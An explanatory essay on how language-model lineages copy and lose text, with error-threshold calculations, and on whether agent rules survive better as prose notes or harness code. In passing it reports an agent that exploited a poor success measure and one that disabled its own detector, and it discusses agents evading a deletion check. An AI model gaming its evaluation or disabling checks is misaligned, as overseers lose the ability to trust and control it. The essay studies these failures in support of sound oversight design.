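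Some code tolerates errors better. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered versions still passed all their tests, though the tests may have missed some of the damage. If Hintze's errors had been harmless that often, the chance that all 17 were lethal would have been only about 1 in 2,400. His errors were misspellings within short programs that had few parts to spare, whereas Schulte and colleagues moved or removed whole instructions.

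### How long a text can be

If each byte has a probability u of going wrong, a text of L bytes comes out perfect with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

With 43 exact copies out of 60 and a length of 1,791 bytes, u is −ln(43/60)/1,791, or about 1.9 errors per 10,000 bytes, which is one error in every three copies. Since there were only 60 copies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 per 10,000 bytes.

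The estimate assumes that every byte is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that the error rate was the same in all three generations. The errors were not quite independent. Four neighbouring characters were wrong in the misspelt file name and two in "evs.", so one mistake apparently makes the next more likely. The figure is therefore better read as the rate at which errors begin. The share of wrong bytes will be higher, but the survival of this lineage depends on the share of perfect copies.

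The chemist Manfred Eigen used this kind of calculation in 1971 to derive what biologists call the error threshold. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* describes it as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate. If the original version leaves σ times as many offspring as the altered versions, it persists only if σQ is greater than 1, which means that

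L < ln σ / u

In the earlier example, where σ was 1.5, the generosity trait disappeared for the same reason once a third of retellings lost it. In biology, an error rate of 1 per cent limits a genome to about 100 units, according to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*. This assumes ln σ is about 1.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes this threshold from extinction. Beyond the threshold, the original gives way to altered versions that can still reproduce. If every error is lethal, as in Hintze's first lineage, no such versions exist and the only danger is extinction. A parent with n offspring leaves nQ exact copies on average, so for the lineage to survive, nQ must exceed 1, which means L < ln n / u. With 20 offspring and the error rate above, the limit is about 16,000 bytes, nine times the length of Hintze's text.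 With two offspring, it is about 3,700 bytes. These limits assume that the error rate per byte stays the same in a longer text.

Comments change the calculation because errors in them do no harm. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derive a formula for this case. If a share λ of all possible errors is harmless and u is small, the limit is approximately

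L < ln σ / (u(1 − λ))

Comments therefore lengthen a text without making it less likely to work, but they still collect errors. At the rate estimated above, the 1,027 bytes of comments would gain a new error in about one copy in six, and a lineage could keep working perfectly while its comments became unreadable.

### Selection for exact copying

The first text already copied itself too well to show much improvement under selection, so Hintze started a population from one that copied itself less accurately. It was 2,750 bytes long, and only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. It kept the settings for the new model's size and training in 48 comment lines. Python ignores these lines, but another part of the program reads them, so a copying error in them could change a setting without breaking anything.

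The population had 100 members, each with the same budget of computing power. Each member used part of its budget to train its own model and the rest to produce offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 offspring drawn at random from the whole population's. The original text had enough budget for 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies, barely enough for the text to survive. At its error rate of about 10.5 per 10,000 bytes, a text in which every error was lethal could be no longer than about 3,000 bytes.

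In the first three generations after the start, only 7 to 12 of the 100 members could reproduce. By generation 16, exact copies made up 92 per cent of offspring, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.3 per 10,000 bytes.

Two copying errors account for this improvement. Each deleted a line break, joining two lines of settings into one that the program couldn't read and so skipped. The first made the new model slightly larger, and the second raised its learning rate. All 88 working members of the last generation had inherited both. No one scored the texts for accuracy, but accurate ones left more working offspring. Hintze reports only one such population, so the experiment shows that selection can improve copying but not how reliably it does so.

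The result also depended on what counted as success. In an earlier trial, Hintze favoured texts that reproduced quickly. An error destroyed one text's settings, so it hardly trained its model and reproduced very quickly. In generation 17, it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent with a perfect score had similarly exploited a poor measure of success.

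### What selection keeps

Hintze then followed three single lineages for longer. At each step, the best of a few offspring replaced the parent, even if it was worse. Each text carried extra content in its comments.

In one lineage, this content was a controller, a row of 64 letters that steers a simulated agent. The agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It has a blind spot between its sensors, so it can succeed only by remembering what it has seen. The controller's score over 80 trials determined which offspring continued. The score started at 47.5 per cent and reached 80 per cent at step 8, 96 per cent at step 72 and 100 per cent at step 107.

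To make this possible, the program deliberately varied the controller by training each new model to change about four of the controller's 64 letters at random and copy everything else accurately. Ordinary copying errors would have supplied far less variation. The language model contributed only random changes to the search, since controllers improved about as fast in 30 simulated lineages where a simple program altered the same letters at random. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a model makes deliberate edits.

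A second lineage carried a shortened version of *Moxon's Master*, a story by Ambrose Bierce about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title, shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and moved steadily away from its original meaning. Words such as "answer" became "answe". Selection, as well as drift, may have shortened the story. Selection in this lineage favoured copies that took fewer resources to make, and a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy, so even text that nobody reads can be selected against.

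The third lineage carried 100 facts written as questions and answers, which had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed. In a question about the sport played at Wimbledon, for instance, "sport" had become "sporo". Each line had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing per step, so half of them would have changed after about 700 steps.

Hintze also tested whether the models could answer questions about these facts. A model trained only to reproduce the text copied all 100 lines but couldn't answer any of the questions. With extra training on the questions, the first model in the lineage answered all 100 correctly. After 300 steps, the model still answered 84 correctly, including at least 10 about the 26 lines that had been altered.

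| Content of the text | Effect on which offspring continued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Determined the score | Perfect after 107 steps |
| Story | Only through the cost of copying it | Garbled and 40 per cent shorter after 300 steps |
| Facts | None intended | 26 of 100 lines changed after 300 steps |

Working code also drifted. Selection in the controller's lineage did not take into account how much work copying took, and at step 2 an error in the code roughly doubled that work. After another error at step 97, the program could no longer write three of the 12 letters that a controller can contain. The lineage kept both errors because neither stopped it from reproducing or lowered its score. The controller improved even though it was in a comment. An error's effect on reproduction mattered more than whether the error was in code or in a comment.

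### Populations that stopped evolving

In another design, offspring inherited the model's weights instead of its text. Each model wrote a controller for the same block-catching game and a program that copied the weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Controllers started with 50 per cent of trials correct and reached averages of only 57 to 60 per cent.

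At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Another 12 stopped mutating because nearly every working program in them had a comment mark in the middle of the line that changes the weights. The computer ignored the rest of that line, so every copy was exact. Each population arrived at this change independently. A program with it produces no defective offspring, so its descendants take over, but they can never improve.

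Hintze tried to prevent this by barring any child identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations under that rule died out.

Selection had lowered mutation rates in earlier artificial-life experiments as well. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied small self-copying programs that competed for resources. They adapted best over the long run with about 4.6 mutations per copy, but when the rate could evolve, it settled far lower. In all 50 direct contests, programs that never mutated drove out otherwise identical programs that mutated at the best long-term rate, in fewer than 40 generations.

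In a simpler environment, however, non-mutating programs won only 2 of 250 contests, presumably because their rivals usually found an improvement in time. Exact copying helps immediately, while variation helps only once a useful change appears, so the outcome depends on how long that takes.

### A larger model

Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model, though small by current standards at 0.6 billion parameters. Such a model can write out a text describing how to make a child model, but it can't write out everything it has learned. The child therefore learned the text directly and the rest from samples of its parent's writing.

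With 2 billion tokens of these samples, the child wrote 16 copies of a 14,258-byte text. Eleven were exact and 13 were functional. This corresponds to about 0.26 errors per 10,000 bytes, a seventh of the rate in the first lineage, although 16 copies allow only a rough estimate.

The child answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 79 for its parent. It passed 39 per cent of its attempts at easy programming tasks, compared with 81 per cent for its parent, and none of its attempts at hard ones. Across seven benchmarks, its margin above chance was about a third of its parent's.

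The method partly explains this contrast. The child saw the exact text repeatedly during training, but it could learn a fact only if the parent happened to write something revealing it. It kept half of the facts its parent was most confident about and a quarter of the others. Repeated retelling and summarising also tend to lose what is unusual.

The experiment doesn't show that a real model can reproduce this way indefinitely. Hintze trained one grandchild, on far fewer samples, and it had no working offspring. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

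### Agents with memory files

A computer copies an agent's files exactly, so the error threshold doesn't limit their length. In this respect, agents begin where Hintze's frozen populations ended up. Comparing agents with his other lineages makes most sense when a model writes out an existing file again.

Large models make copying errors too. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced contract clauses exactly only 56 per cent of the time. Some of the errors resemble those in Hintze's work. For example, a small model copying a random key wrote a lower-case "p" instead of a capital. Other errors came from models stopping too early or carrying on too long. The contract test also required the model to find the right clause and put it in a set format, so not every failure was a copying error. Small models trained specifically for the task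 scored above 90 per cent.

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes such failures partly to how models learn. Training reduces the average error per token but doesn't guarantee that a long output will be error-free. Models also learn to be helpful and concise, which can lead them to shorten or reorganise a text when they should repeat it.

The error rate also depends on the text being copied. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings with many repeated patterns. All three often failed, and they did worse on more repetitive strings. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model finds its place by looking for a passage like the one it has just written, so similar passages can send it to the wrong spot. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading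 models can copy random strings accurately and still fail on repetitive ones. A single rate per byte, like the one estimated for Hintze's first lineage, would therefore be misleading for these models. A notes file with many near-identical entries may be harder to copy than a more varied file of the same length.

Editing causes more damage than plain copying. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models documents from 52 fields. A model made a change, such as splitting a ledger into several files, and then had to reverse it. After ten pairs of edits, three leading models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content. Python programs were the only kind of document that most of the 19 models tested kept almost intact.

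Hintze's tiny models made errors in both code and comments, and the errors differed mainly in how much harm they did. Large models may also make fewer errors in code to begin with, at least in a language as common as Python. Newer models may do better on the other documents as well.

Damage slowed after the first edits in these tests, probably because the most fragile content was lost first. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 per cent after the first pair of edits. If every pair had done the same proportional damage, it would have scored 72 per cent after ten pairs, but it scored 81.

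The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A model that knows English would read "sporo" as "sport" and could correct it. But when a large model rewrites a note, the result is usually fluent even if the meaning has changed. "Invoice dates put the day first" looks correct, and a later agent couldn't tell from it that Harlow's name is missing.

The largest difference is that agents read their notes, whereas nothing read the story in Hintze's comments. If someone tests the agents and keeps the better ones, a note that affects how well an agent works can come under selection, as the controller did. But the test protects only the notes that agents need to pass it. Suppose the company checks its agents every month on ordinary invoices, and one supplier, which writes dates in the American format, sends an invoice once a year. The agents could lose the rule for that supplier in any rewrite,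 whether it is a sentence in the notes or a branch of a function, and still pass every monthly check before the invoice arrives.

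## Which traits need code and which need prose

The rule for the supplier with American dates works equally well as prose or code until someone rewrites it. Other traits depend more on their form, and some seem to survive only as code that a later agent can run or only as prose that it can read.

### The removal test

One way to test whether a trait depends on code or prose is to remove one kind of record and see whether later agents still show the trait. This takes four groups of agents with the same model and tasks: one with both code and prose, one with only code, one with only prose, and one with neither. If the group with neither shows the trait as often as the others, the trait didn't come from the records.

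Deleting a record shows where a lineage keeps a trait now, but the lineage may be able to keep it elsewhere too. If the date rule exists only as a function, deleting the function removes the rule, even though a written note would have preserved it. So to test whether a trait needs code or prose, someone has to write the best possible version of the record's content in the other form before deleting the record. Comments in a program normally count as prose, because only a reader can use them.

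None of the studies described here runs the whole test, but several run parts of it. The table shows the results they suggest.

| Trait | Agents with only prose | Agents with only code |
|---|---|---|
| A long, exact procedure | Rebuild it each time, with some errors | Keep it |
| A method the agent couldn't work out | Keep it only if the note gives every step | Keep it |
| A check that runs even if the agent has forgotten the rule | Lose it | Keep it |
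| A defect that nobody notices | Often work around it | Keep it |
| The purpose of a rule | Keep it | Have to guess it |
| A doubt or warning | Keep it if nobody rewrites the note | Mostly lose it |
| A judgement about when a procedure applies | Keep it | Keep it for the cases the programmer foresaw |

### Long procedures and hidden defects

*AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026) describes the Agent Instruction Protocol, a format that divides a skill into steps. Scripts carry out the steps that need no judgement, and written descriptions cover the rest. Each step lists its inputs and outputs, so software can check the structure before anyone uses the skill.

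Claude Opus 4.7 converted human-written skills for 27 SkillsBench tasks into this format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each task five times with each version. Conversion raised the pass rate from 53.3 to 67.4 per cent. The average score rose on 12 tasks, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 13 (p = 0.011).

Some of the largest gains came from skills that had been mostly prose. The original skill for grouping observations of clouds on Mars had 309 lines of text and no code. In each attempt, Sonnet had to write its own program to search 847 combinations of settings, and it failed at least two of the five attempts. With the converted skill, it passed all five.

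Opus, a stronger model than Sonnet, wrote the scripts, so the experiment can't show how much the format itself contributed. A fair removal test would also let Opus improve the prose. Sonnet still clearly benefited from having procedures it could run.

Code also passed on a defect. An early skill for writing job offers, converted from prose to code, looked for a field called `RELOCATION` instead of `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`. All five attempts with the code failed in the same way, while agents with the original prose passed all five. An agent that reads an instruction to fill in the relocation section can find the right name in the template. This defect was easy to find because every test failed, but a function that returns a plausible wrong date could go unnoticed for many generations.

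Code can give an agent a method it couldn't have worked out itself, but only if someone else has worked it out first. In an early trial on three tasks, agents passed 11 of 15 attempts with human-written skills and none with skills that a model had written from the task instructions alone. Blumenfeld and Webber traced the failures to wrong methods in the scripts, including a map projection that distorted the results.

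### One prohibition in two forms

Suppose a company wants its agents to ask before deleting anything. It can put the sentence "Ask the user before deleting files" in their notes, or it can add a check that the harness runs before every command. In simplified form:

```python
def before_command(command):
    if command.split()[0] == "rm" and not user_approved(command):
        raise Blocked("Ask the user before deleting files.")
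```

`rm` is the usual command for deleting a file. The harness runs this check whatever the agent has read or decided.

| What the agent is about to do | With the sentence | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Run `rm report.txt` after a summary has dropped the rule | Deletes the file | Has to ask |
| Run `find . -name "*.txt" -delete` | Probably asks | Deletes the files |
| Save a new report over an old one | May realise that this destroys the old report, and ask | Overwrites the report |
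| Run `rm` on a temporary file it made a minute ago | May reasonably go ahead | Has to ask |

A programmer can close some of these gaps. The harness could withdraw the agent's permission to delete files, which would also stop the `find` command, or it could back up every file before a change. But someone has to think of each gap, and an agent can also delete database rows or close an online account. An agent that knows why the rule exists can apply it to cases that nobody listed, though it may misjudge them.

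Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, tested both forms on a wider range of rules. His system turns the rules in a project's instruction file into checks on an agent's commands and code. On 300 programming tasks, compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks, 67.0 per cent with the instructions alone, and 50.3 per cent when a model reflected on the work and gave feedback.

When ContextCov blocks a command, it shows the agent the rule and what to do instead, so the agent gets the prose when it needs it. Some rules are too vague for an exact check. For example, the instructions for Microsoft's code editor forbid changing one component by altering settings that belong to another. Software can't reliably detect this from file names, so ContextCov uses a model to judge whether the rule was broken and only issues a warning.

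A check is no protection if the agents can disable it, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its detector. A lineage that edits its own harness could lose a deletion check the same way, especially if selection favours agents that finish quickly. The check should therefore be in software the agents can't change.

### Enforcing a whole procedure

*Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the order of work. Its skill for repairing code normally has four stages: reproduce the fault, patch it, verify the repair and report. The harness records the current stage and offers the agent only the tools for that stage. If verification fails, the agent goes back to patching. It can't finish until the checks pass and the required files exist, but it still decides what caused the fault and how to fix it.

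Zhang and colleagues' harness, FairyClaw, scored 0.746 out of 1 on 75 tasks with GPT-5.4, the highest of the six harnesses tested. The next two scored 0.744 and 0.740 but used 83,800 and 97,000 tokens per task, compared with FairyClaw's 46,800. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, FairyClaw again used the fewest tokens but came fourth. The harnesses differ in many ways, and the researchers did not test the same skills written as prose. The experiment suggests that this design saves tokens, but it is weak evidence that enforcement produces better work.

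Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, compared code and prose more directly. They had a model compile 11 skills for work with strict rules, such as handling medical data, into programs that control the order of steps. When four models, including Claude Opus 5, read the original skills, they met between 26.2 and 54.0 per cent of the requirements on average. With programs compiled by Opus 5, all four met 100 per cent.

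GPT-5 judged compliance and could see the program's structure as well as the record of each run, which may have favoured the compiled version. An agent can also meet every requirement and still make wrong decisions. For example, a program can make sure that the agent checks for the necessary agreement before it sends patient data to another company, but the check may never run if the model fails to recognise the data as patient data.

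Agents sometimes fail to follow prose because they misread its logic. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score or recently needed acute treatment. An agent may read "or" as "and" and turn away patients who meet only one condition. Compiling such workflows into explicit steps raised success by 28 percentage points on 488 problems. It also made results 32 points more consistent between models, which matters for a lineage because its owner may change the model.

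### Reasons, doubts and exceptions

If the company deletes its notes and keeps only the deletion check, later agents can see that `rm` needs approval but not why, because several reasons would fit the same code. If the company wants to avoid losing work, a good backup might make approval unnecessary. But if it has a legal duty to keep records, the user's approval might not be enough. More generally, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues for code as the medium in which agents reason and act, but excludes human intent from what counts as code.

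Doubts are also hard to pass on as code. A programmer can write `confidence = 0.6`, but the number changes nothing until a program or a reader uses it. A required parameter, like the one in the scripts for m0r0, makes a later agent supply a value but doesn't explain what was uncertain. A note can be more specific: "I have seen this on only two invoices, both from the London office." An agent with an invoice from Leeds then knows what to check. Repeated retelling tends to remove doubts, so agents need to copy such a note as exactly as they would a program.

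Prose is also better at describing when a procedure applies, if the cases vary too much to list. Jiang and colleagues give an example from websites. An instruction to fill in the departure field can still work after a redesign because the agent can find the field itself, while an instruction to click the element with a particular identifier fails once the identifier changes.

### Facts about a person

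Most systems store an assistant's knowledge of its user as text and retrieve whatever looks relevant. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) tests storing it as a program instead. After each conversation, a model adds new facts to a text list and never deletes any. Periodically, it uses the whole list to write a new set of Python objects, such as a passport with an expiry date, and functions that check these objects for problems.

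In one example, a user mentions a severe penicillin allergy in March 2024, and ten months later a doctor prescribes amoxicillin. The central part of the check is:

```python
for drug in medications:
    for allergy in allergies:
        if drug.drug_class == allergy.drug_class:
            alert(drug, allergy)
```

The software runs this check whenever the record changes, so the user doesn't have to ask. But the check works only because a model recorded both entries under the penicillin class. If the model had recorded amoxicillin only as an antibiotic, the check would have missed the conflict every time.

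Li also ran a removal test, taking away one kind of record at a time and asking 300 questions about past conversations.

| Record removed | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0 |
| Python objects | 76.7 |
| Original conversations | 70.7 |
| Text list of facts | 68.7 |

Removing the Python objects made little difference, and the small drop could be chance (p = 0.67). The text was more useful for simply recalling a fact.

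On questions that require counting, such as how many trips abroad the user took in a year, the program answered 99 of 100 correctly. Two systems that retrieve selected pieces of text answered 43 and 6 correctly, mainly because they retrieved only some of the records. A model with all the records in its context answered 94 correctly, and all 100 when it could also run Python. An agent therefore needs complete records and a way to calculate, but it doesn't have to inherit the calculation. Organising the records in advance becomes cheaper after 3 to 11 questions.

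Automatic checks raised the share of problems the assistant warned about from 52.5 to 100 per cent in 40 test cases, but Mem0, a text-based system, reached 90 per cent. On 20 harder cases, the checks scored 85 per cent and Mem0 80 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Code makes such warnings more dependable, but a good reader can produce most of them from text.

Storing facts as code doesn't protect them from rewriting. When a model updated the program after every conversation, correct answers fell to 65.7 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for a plain list of facts. Even the better version of the program has a notes field for facts that fit nowhere else, which held 423 facts across five sets of conversations. It is therefore best to keep facts about a person as text that nobody rewrites, and to use code for calculations and for checks that nobody will think to request.

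### Programs that contain prose

The strongest objection to this sorting is that no trait belongs to only one kind of record. A program can contain a paragraph of advice or call a model to make a judgement, as the compiled skills in *SIGIL* do. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes compiled skills with stated limits, beyond which the agent returns to its ordinary reasoning and tools. A capable agent can also turn prose into a program. If it can write the deletion check from the sentence, then after losing the check it only has to spend time writing it again.

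Many useful records combine code and prose. In a customer-support skill described in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a written manual explains the work, and a script checks that every quoted passage appears in the cited article. The script can't check whether the passage answers the customer's question. Jiang and colleagues warn that when the instructions and the code in such a record conflict, the agent has to choose between them.

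The distinction in *METIS* between running a record and reading it still holds, although the objection is right about files. A paragraph inside a Python file still has to be read, and the result of a program that calls a model is no more certain than the model's answer.

The best division between code and prose depends partly on the agent reading it. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) moved the general policy of three harnesses, such as when to check work or try again, from code into prose. They left tests and other exact operations in code. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed.

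| Kind of task | Policy in code | Policy in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| Using a command line | 36.0 | 53.9 |
| Using desktop programs | 47.1 | 46.3 |

The command-line comparison may be unfair to code, because that harness came from a search that used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the software tasks, the prose version used about 2.2 million input tokens, while the code version used 284,000. Still, even a small current model can follow prose instructions for much of what programmers used to put in code.

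As models improve, they should need fewer stored procedures, because they can work out more for themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with ASPIRE's library than without it. But the value of code doesn't fall steadily as models improve. On SkillsBench, the compiled skills from *SIGIL* raised scores by 34.1 percentage points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5 for GLM-5.2 and 20.8 for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four models tested.

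Checks depend less on the reader, because they are meant to work when the reader fails. A better model will break the rule less often, but it may also be better at finding a command the check doesn't cover. Reasons and doubts depend on the reader most, because a model that can't apply them gains nothing from inheriting them. However capable an agent is, it can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as how Harlow writes its dates, without a record or new evidence.

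### What neither record carries

Some behaviour comes from the model's weights. The instructions for Microsoft's editor forbid brackets around a single parameter in a certain kind of function. Sharma suggests that agents may add them anyway because such brackets are common in the code they learned from. A note can discourage this habit and a check can catch it, but neither causes it. The same is true of a model's tendency to be generous in the giving game or to shorten a text when retelling it.

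A lineage can pass on such dispositions only by keeping the same weights or training new ones. Jiang and colleagues note that skills learned in weights can capture patterns that people find hard to write down, though these skills are also hard to inspect. Agents can describe some of these patterns in a note, but how well a successor imitates the description depends on its own weights. In Hintze's experiment with a larger model, the child likewise inherited the text far more completely than its parent's knowledge.

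This is why the removal test needs a group of agents with neither record. If those agents also ask before deleting files, the habit probably comes from training. The company could then delete both the sentence and the check and see no change until it switched to a model that doesn't ask.
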